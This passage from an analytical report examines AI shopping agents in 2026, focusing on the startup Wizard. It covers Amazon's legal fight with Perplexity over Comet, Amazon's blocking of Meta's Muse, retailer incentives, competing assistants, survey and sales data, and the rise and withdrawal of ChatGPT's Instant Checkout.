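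But the decision concerns only the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, and only on the evidence the judges had. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September.

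Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is about how Comet connects to Amazon, it could matter a lot, because the August ruling relied on Perplexity's servers never communicating directly with Amazon's. There seems to have been no later ruling by early December, so Amazon has failed to stop Comet for now but could still win the case.

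### Why a Perplexity victory would do little for Wizard

Wizard sells Best Buy's products under an agreement and sends shoppers to other retailers' sites to pay. This largely avoids Perplexity's legal problem, since Wizard doesn't need to enter anyone's Amazon account, but it also lets any retailer refuse checkout within Wizard.

Even a complete victory for Perplexity would help Wizard only if Wizard built a browser like Comet. The August ruling depended on the customer's own browser connecting to Amazon. Wizard is a website, so if it collected Amazon's pages, its own servers would make the requests and it couldn't use the same defence. Meta may have a similar problem, because each person's Muse agent runs on a dedicated machine that Meta provides.

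Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

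An Amazon spokesperson said shopping agents should respect a store's decision about whether to take part, just as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Wizard's native checkout already meets that standard, but Wizard still has no Amazon listings.

### Why retailers cooperate or refuse

The obvious reason for retailers to cooperate is to get new orders. Walmart (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would sell through ChatGPT. Three months later, Kang (2026) reported that Walmart had partnered with Google on AI-assisted shopping in Gemini. P2PI describes the people who come to retailers from ChatGPT as "higher-intent shoppers", who are closer to buying than most visitors.

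Retailers can also learn from agents what people want before they choose a shop. If 500 people ask for sweat-resistant headphones that fold up and hardly any buy a pair, there may be a gap in Best Buy's range. Best Buy's own website records only the searches of people who visit it. Wizard would have to share those requests with retailers, and it doesn't seem to have said whether it does. Both benefits also depend on how many people use the agent, so ChatGPT has far more to offer a retailer than Wizard.

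Advertising is probably Amazon's strongest reason to refuse. SiliconANGLE suggests that tens of billions of dollars of Amazon's advertising income could be at risk if agents do the browsing. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, adds that retailers like Amazon want human attention so they can also suggest extra purchases. An agent that Allouah and colleagues tested was slightly less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored", so advertisers would have little reason to pay to reach it.

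Retailers also want to control how their products appear. Amazon complains that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its pages and shows people products that don't reflect their shopping history. The retail adviser Scot Wingo told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". If Amazon only shipped what other companies' agents ordered, customers would have less reason to start their shopping there.

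Smaller retailers have the same worry. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) reports that 86% of merchants expect AI agents to divert traffic from their websites. Many would rather have their own assistant. Walmart's customers spend 40% more per order when they use its assistant, Sparky, and Lowe's customers are three times as likely to buy when they use its assistant, Mylow. These figures may overstate the assistants' effect, because someone about to make a large purchase has more reason to ask for help.

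Fraud is another concern, even for retailers that cooperate. Glossy reports that Target warned customers about purchases made through its planned partnership with Gemini.

Amazon's own Buy for Me feature uses an AI agent to buy from other brands' websites for people using Amazon's app. The Information reports that some small retailers objected that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and some said the listings contained errors. Amazon says the feature operates transparently, but these retailers wanted to decide whether to take part, the same choice Amazon demands from Meta.

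### Best Buy's assistant and Walmart's list

Best Buy, the only named partner for Wizard's native checkout, now has its own AI assistant. Wassel (2026), in *Best Buy emphasizes expert support with AI shopping assistant*, reports that the retailer has begun gradually rolling out Ask Blue, which it discussed on its August earnings call. Ask Blue uses product details, reviews, prices and stock to compare products or check whether they work together. It can also connect customers to a support specialist.

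That is much of what Wizard does for electronics, but Wizard can also compare several shops. Someone who has already decided to buy from Best Buy may have little use for it. Best Buy still has a reason to keep its connection to Wizard, which can bring it people who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. If Wizard sends few such customers, Best Buy may not think the connection is worth much more work.

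A retailer can also cooperate with an agent while deciding which products to show it. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from. Shoppers and sellers can't see how Walmart ranks those products.

Suppose a shop sells 400 pairs of headphones under $300 but shows an agent only 20 of them. The agent could rank those 20 perfectly and still miss the best pair. If the shop favoured brands that advertise with it when choosing the 20, the results would be biased even though the agent accepted no ads. Walmart may not do this, but an outsider would find it hard to tell.

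The same problem could affect Wizard's promise that brands can't pay to influence its results. Wizard can do all the ranking itself if Best Buy gives it the whole catalogue, but if Best Buy answers each search with a selection of products, Best Buy chooses which products Wizard can rank. Modern Retail mentions "direct product APIs", connections that let one company's software request data from another's, which could work either way. Wizard could settle this by saying which method it uses.

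### Have retailers done "a 180"?

Bridgeford has said that retailers have done "a 180" on shopping agents. PYMNTS, in its article on her May interview, describes them as "scrambling" to make sure their products show up when agents shop. Some retailers clearly want this. Shopify opened its catalogue to Muse, Best Buy connected its systems to Wizard, and Walmart works with OpenAI, Google and Meta. But Walmart is a poor example of a reversal, since it announced its OpenAI partnership seven months before the interview.

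Amazon, the largest online retailer, has increasingly restricted AI bots and agents. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports that Amazon added six AI bots to its robots.txt file in August 2025. That November, Amazon sued Perplexity and added two more bots from OpenAI, including the one that fetches live information for ChatGPT users. It blocked Muse in September 2026, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

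Retailers were still divided in November 2026, when Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* reported that some sites accepted agents while others, including Amazon, blocked them. Many retailers do want AI agents to recommend their products, as Bridgeford says, but only Best Buy is known to have let Wizard complete the sale.

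## Whether shoppers will use a separate shopping agent

Even if every retailer cooperated, people would still have to choose Wizard over an assistant they already use. Bridgeford argues that a better product can overcome a smaller audience. "Distribution doesn't create a great product," she told AdExchanger, adding that Google has long had the best distribution but has delivered little in shopping. She named the property site Zillow and the travel site Kayak as specialists that are superior in their fields.

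The retail adviser Scot Wingo told Modern Retail that a startup can build a good way to find products and still struggle to reach consumers or change how they shop. "It's just too hard to get human attention," he said. If Wingo and Bridgeford are both right, Wizard will be a good product that few people use.

### What Kayak and Zillow had

Kayak is the closer parallel, because it compared many sellers and sent its users elsewhere to book. It also survived direct competition from Google, which bought the company that made Kayak's flight search software in 2011 and launched its own flight search the same year. But Kayak attracted much of its audience through marketing, on which it spent roughly half its revenue in the years before it went public in 2012.

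Zillow launched in 2006 with free estimates of what tens of millions of American homes were worth. People looked up their own house and then their neighbours', so the site attracted visitors who had no plans to move. Wizard has no similar feature to attract people who aren't shopping.

Both sites also had more orderly data than Wizard does. Airlines already distributed their fares through a few central systems, and estate agents pooled their listings in regional databases. Wizard has to assemble its catalogue from many shops that describe the same product differently. If it does that well, the catalogue could become an advantage, but its rivals are building catalogues too.

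Shoppers also have less at stake than travellers or home buyers. A traveller may save $150 by checking one more site, and someone buying a house will check every site. Someone buying headphones might save $20, and often already has ChatGPT open.

Price comparison sites such as Shopzilla and NexTag are a less encouraging precedent. They specialised in shopping and covered many retailers, but depended on Google for visitors. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. It found that traffic from Google to certain rival sites had suddenly fallen by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany. A specialist is safer if its users come to it directly, which Wizard can achieve only if shoppers get into the habit of using it.

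Wizard could cover its payroll with a far smaller audience than ChatGPT's, though. On the earlier assumptions, it would need about 2.2 million orders a year, or four each from 550,000 customers. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. But winning those customers at $30 each would cost $16.5 million, about a third of the money Wizard is known to have raised.

Some specialists avoid this cost by selling to retailers, which already have customers. In *'These guys have a lane'*, Brady (2026) describes Verneek, a small AI company whose clients include Nordstrom and Ralph Lauren. Nordstrom's co-chief executive, Pete Nordstrom, said he needs partners who understand retail, not more AI tools. Brady doesn't know whether Verneek's technology is better than everyone else's but thinks its specialisation has given it an edge over some big competitors. Verneek's example supports Bridgeford's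 belief in specialists, but not her decision to stop selling to businesses.

### Wizard and its rivals in late 2026

The table compares Wizard with four large assistants and Daydream, the fashion startup. Some of the figures are from 2025 because the companies publish them irregularly.

| Service | Shops covered | Paying inside the service | Ads | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard | Many, but not Amazon | Some Best Buy products | None | Not published |
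| ChatGPT | Shopify merchants and many large chains | Through AI agents, for US Pro subscribers | On the free and Go plans | 1.2 billion people a week |
| Gemini | Many | Walmart, Target and some others | None as of February | Hundreds of millions a month |
| Copilot | Many | Participating shops | Yes | About 150 million a month in late 2025, including workplace versions |
| Rufus | Amazon and some brands' own sites | Yes | Yes | 300 million users in 2025 |
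| Daydream | Fashion only | Not at launch | Relied on commission at launch | Unknown |

Wizard's clearest difference is that it shows no ads. Its product coverage is less distinctive. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) lists Best Buy, the partner that gives Wizard its best data, among the chains that supply product data to ChatGPT, Wizard's largest competitor. It also lists Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, The Home Depot and Wayfair. Shopify merchants' products appear in ChatGPT without any extra work by the merchants.

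ChatGPT might get Amazon's products first. Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Forrester suggested that the two companies could dominate AI shopping together. But seven months later, Amazon still planned to block OpenAI's shopping agents.

Gemini can already sell goods from Walmart, a much larger retailer than Best Buy. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the arrangement would include Walmart's warehouse chain, Sam's Club, but would at first exclude fresh food, frozen food and goods from Walmart's outside sellers. Gemini can also suggest products to people who haven't asked for any. Someone who asks how to get red wine out of a rug might see a link to a stain remover. Wizard doesn't have that opportunity, because people go there only after deciding to shop.

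Rufus has a similar advantage because it is built into Amazon, where people already shop. PPC Land credits it with $12 billion of sales in 2025, but that figure may include many purchases that people would have made anyway.

Meta's Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store ten days after its release, passing ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). By late November, it was placing 53% of the AI agent orders in data from Forter, a fraud prevention company, as reported in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). People will evidently try a new agent, but Meta could promote Muse to billions of existing users. Wizard had been open for nine months by late November but had started without such an audience.

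### How people use AI when they shop

Surveys before the 2026 holidays found that many Americans planned to shop with AI, but the estimates varied. *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (Bennett, 2026) reports that 49% of people surveyed by the National Retail Federation planned to use it for help with holiday purchases. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) gives a figure of 69% from Impact, which sells software for managing affiliate programmes. Differences in the questions or the people surveyed could explain the gap.

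Wizard doesn't perfectly fit the uses people had in mind. In Impact's survey, finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions tied for first. People also planned to ask for product recommendations and review summaries, which are Wizard's strengths. Wizard is weaker at comparing prices because it doesn't have Amazon's prices.

More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that only one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. The other AI users presumably began in a shop or a search engine and asked a chatbot later, perhaps to compare two products they had already found.

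Visits to online shops from AI tools are still rising quickly, but less quickly than before. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that clicks from AI services to US retail sites rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday and 1,373% over two years, so the traffic grew almost eightfold in the first year and less than doubled in the second. Adobe doesn't give AI's share of all visits, which could still be small.

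Very few shoppers let an AI agent place their orders. Manic puts the share at about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday. If half of all orders came from people who had used AI to choose what to buy, those orders outnumbered the ones placed by agents by about 3,000 to one. Manic's figure doesn't count against Wizard's main business, because shoppers who follow a link and pay on the retailer's site are placing the order themselves.

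Agents' orders are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders with the merchants Forter serves over Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. If that growth rate also applied to Manic's figure, agents placed only about one order in 1.2 million the year before. Shopify's increase was much smaller. Ehsan points out in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (2026) that nobody has put a dollar value on these sales.

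The average agent order in Forter's data was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. That is encouraging for a company paid by commission, although early users of shopping agents may be richer than most people or buy more electronics.

Surveys also find that people research with AI more readily than they buy through it. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* describes a March survey in which regular users of AI answer services in the United States, Britain and Canada put completing a purchase last among their uses, with asking general questions and researching products as the top two. Claw Times cites a survey by the marketing software company Semrush in which 22% of more than 1,000 US consumers had bought a product inside an AI tool. The 22% includes anyone who has ever done so, which helps explain why it seems high beside one order in 6,150.

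*AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) also reports that most consumers verify an AI recommendation before buying, especially when the product is expensive or related to health. In a survey of 501 Australians by Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, 78% said they trust the recommendations they get from AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. The two findings are compatible, since people can trust a recommendation enough to consider it and still read reviews before buying.

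This habit of checking makes links more useful than Bridgeford's criticism of "chat" without shopping implies, because the retailer's page is a good place to check a product. But it also makes Wizard somewhat less appealing, because someone who checks all five products saves little time.

None of these surveys shows that people want a separate app or website for AI shopping. Someone who asks ChatGPT about headphones counts as an AI shopper in all of them, and may see no reason to open Wizard.

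### The rise and fall of Instant Checkout

OpenAI ran the largest public test of native checkout. It launched Instant Checkout with Stripe in ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, at first for products from Etsy and Shopify merchants. Two weeks later, Walmart announced that its customers would be able to "simply chat and buy". Walmart eventually made about 200,000 products available this way.

OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026, after about five months. The same day, Walmart's Daniel Danker called it "a very temporary moment in time" at an investor conference, according to Retail Insight Network. On 24 March, OpenAI said the first version hadn't been flexible enough, so merchants would use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

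Flexibility was probably only part of the reason. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) reports that several people involved said Instant Checkout didn't drive sales. Few merchants had joined, so shoppers often wouldn't have found the option on the product they wanted, and merchants had little reason to join while so few people were buying. Wizard has the same problem and a much smaller audience.

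ChatGPT then moved closer to the way most of Wizard's results work. Shopify's merchants now complete sales in their own online stores, which open in a browser inside the ChatGPT app or in a new tab. Retailers can also build apps that run within ChatGPT, but Forrester found that most retailers with these apps still seemed to send customers to their own sites to pay. Walmart put its assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT and linked the basket there to the one on its website and app.

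OpenAI returned to payments in November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets OpenAI's AI agents pay without seeing the user's card details. The user approves each purchase and completes a security check. Instant Checkout had required each merchant to build a connection, but shops can accept wallet payments with their existing systems, as long as they don't block the agent or mistake it for a fraudster.

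The wallet is initially available only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, and OpenAI has published no sales figures for it. If the wallet works, ChatGPT could buy from thousands of shops that have no agreement with OpenAI, while Wizard is still adding retailers one at a time. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, called the wallet the "next step" after product discovery. So OpenAI has given up on its first method of selling inside ChatGPT but still wants to complete purchases.

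### Does sending shoppers to another site lose sales?

WIRED reported that Walmart's conversion rate when shoppers paid inside ChatGPT was only a third of its rate when they followed a link. This is surprising because paying inside the agent takes fewer steps, and each extra step gives a shopper another chance to give up.

WIRED, as quoted in Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal*, describes that rate as the share of users who bought an item that ChatGPT showed them. It therefore seems to include people who saw a link and never clicked. If the link figure had counted only people who clicked, it would have left out everyone who lost interest before clicking, making the comparison unfair to native checkout.

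But Walmart didn't randomly assign shoppers to the two methods, and each method sold different products. PPC Land reports that vitamins and protein supplements were among the best sellers inside ChatGPT, particularly with people who had asked about weight-loss drugs. The linked products may have been easier to sell. Walmart also hasn't published the two rates or the number of purchases behind them.

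Much of the difference may come from a flaw in Instant Checkout that Wizard could avoid. People had to buy each item separately, and Danker said they feared getting five boxes when they wanted one. Someone with peanut butter and foil already in a Walmart basket couldn't add an item from ChatGPT, and a small separate order could come with a delivery charge.

This matters less for headphones, which people often buy without other items. Wizard's planned universal cart could also put several Best Buy products into one order, but it might not include items already in the shopper's basket on Best Buy's own site. Walmart solved this problem by linking its baskets.

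PPC Land suggests that shoppers are also reassured by seeing their whole cart on a site they have used before. If people hesitated to pay inside ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions already used, they may hesitate more with Wizard. By August 2025, Meta had also moved checkout for Facebook and Instagram shops back to merchants' websites, saying that this gave businesses more control.

Microsoft has published figures that seem to show the opposite. It said that shopping journeys involving Copilot led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes, and that conversion was 194% higher when people clearly intended to shop. These figures compare shopping with and without Copilot, not paying inside Copilot and following a link. Microsoft probably collected the data before Copilot had its own checkout. People who ask an assistant about a product may also already be closer to buying.

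Adobe's data shows that links from AI tools can produce a lot of sales. The data covers more than a trillion visits to US retail sites and compares visitors who clicked a link in an AI service with those who came from elsewhere, such as social media, email or paid search. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) gives the September figures. Dividing revenue per visit by purchases per visit gives the relative order size.

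| AI visitors compared with others | Cyber Monday 2025 | September 2026 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases per visit | 17% more | 90% more | 72% more |
| Revenue per visit | 35% more | 83% more | 103% more |
| Revenue per order (calculated) | 15% more | 4% less | 18% more |

AI visitors are therefore worth more mainly because they buy more often, not because they place much larger orders. On Cyber Monday, they also spent 94% more time on retailers' sites than other visitors and looked at 47% more pages, so many were probably still comparing products or checking what the AI had told them.

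But *OpenAI pulls back on ChatGPT checkout* mentions an earlier study, from October 2025, in which visits from ChatGPT earned online shops little money. Both results can be true if each visit was valuable but there were few of them. AI visitors' advantage in purchases per visit has also grown a great deal since then.

Adobe's figures don't show whether links lose sales, because they leave out people who never clicked. Suppose Wizard shows a pair of headphones to 100 people, 40 follow the link and four buy. The retailer would record a conversion rate of 10%, but only 4% of the people who saw the headphones would have bought them. Native checkout would increase sales if more than 4% of the people shown the headphones bought them.

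Wizard could test whether letting shoppers pay inside Wizard changes how often they buy and return Best Buy's products. It would show half of its shoppers a payment button and the other half a link to the same item. If purchase rates differed as much as Walmart's did, say 3% against 1%, about 800 shoppers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.
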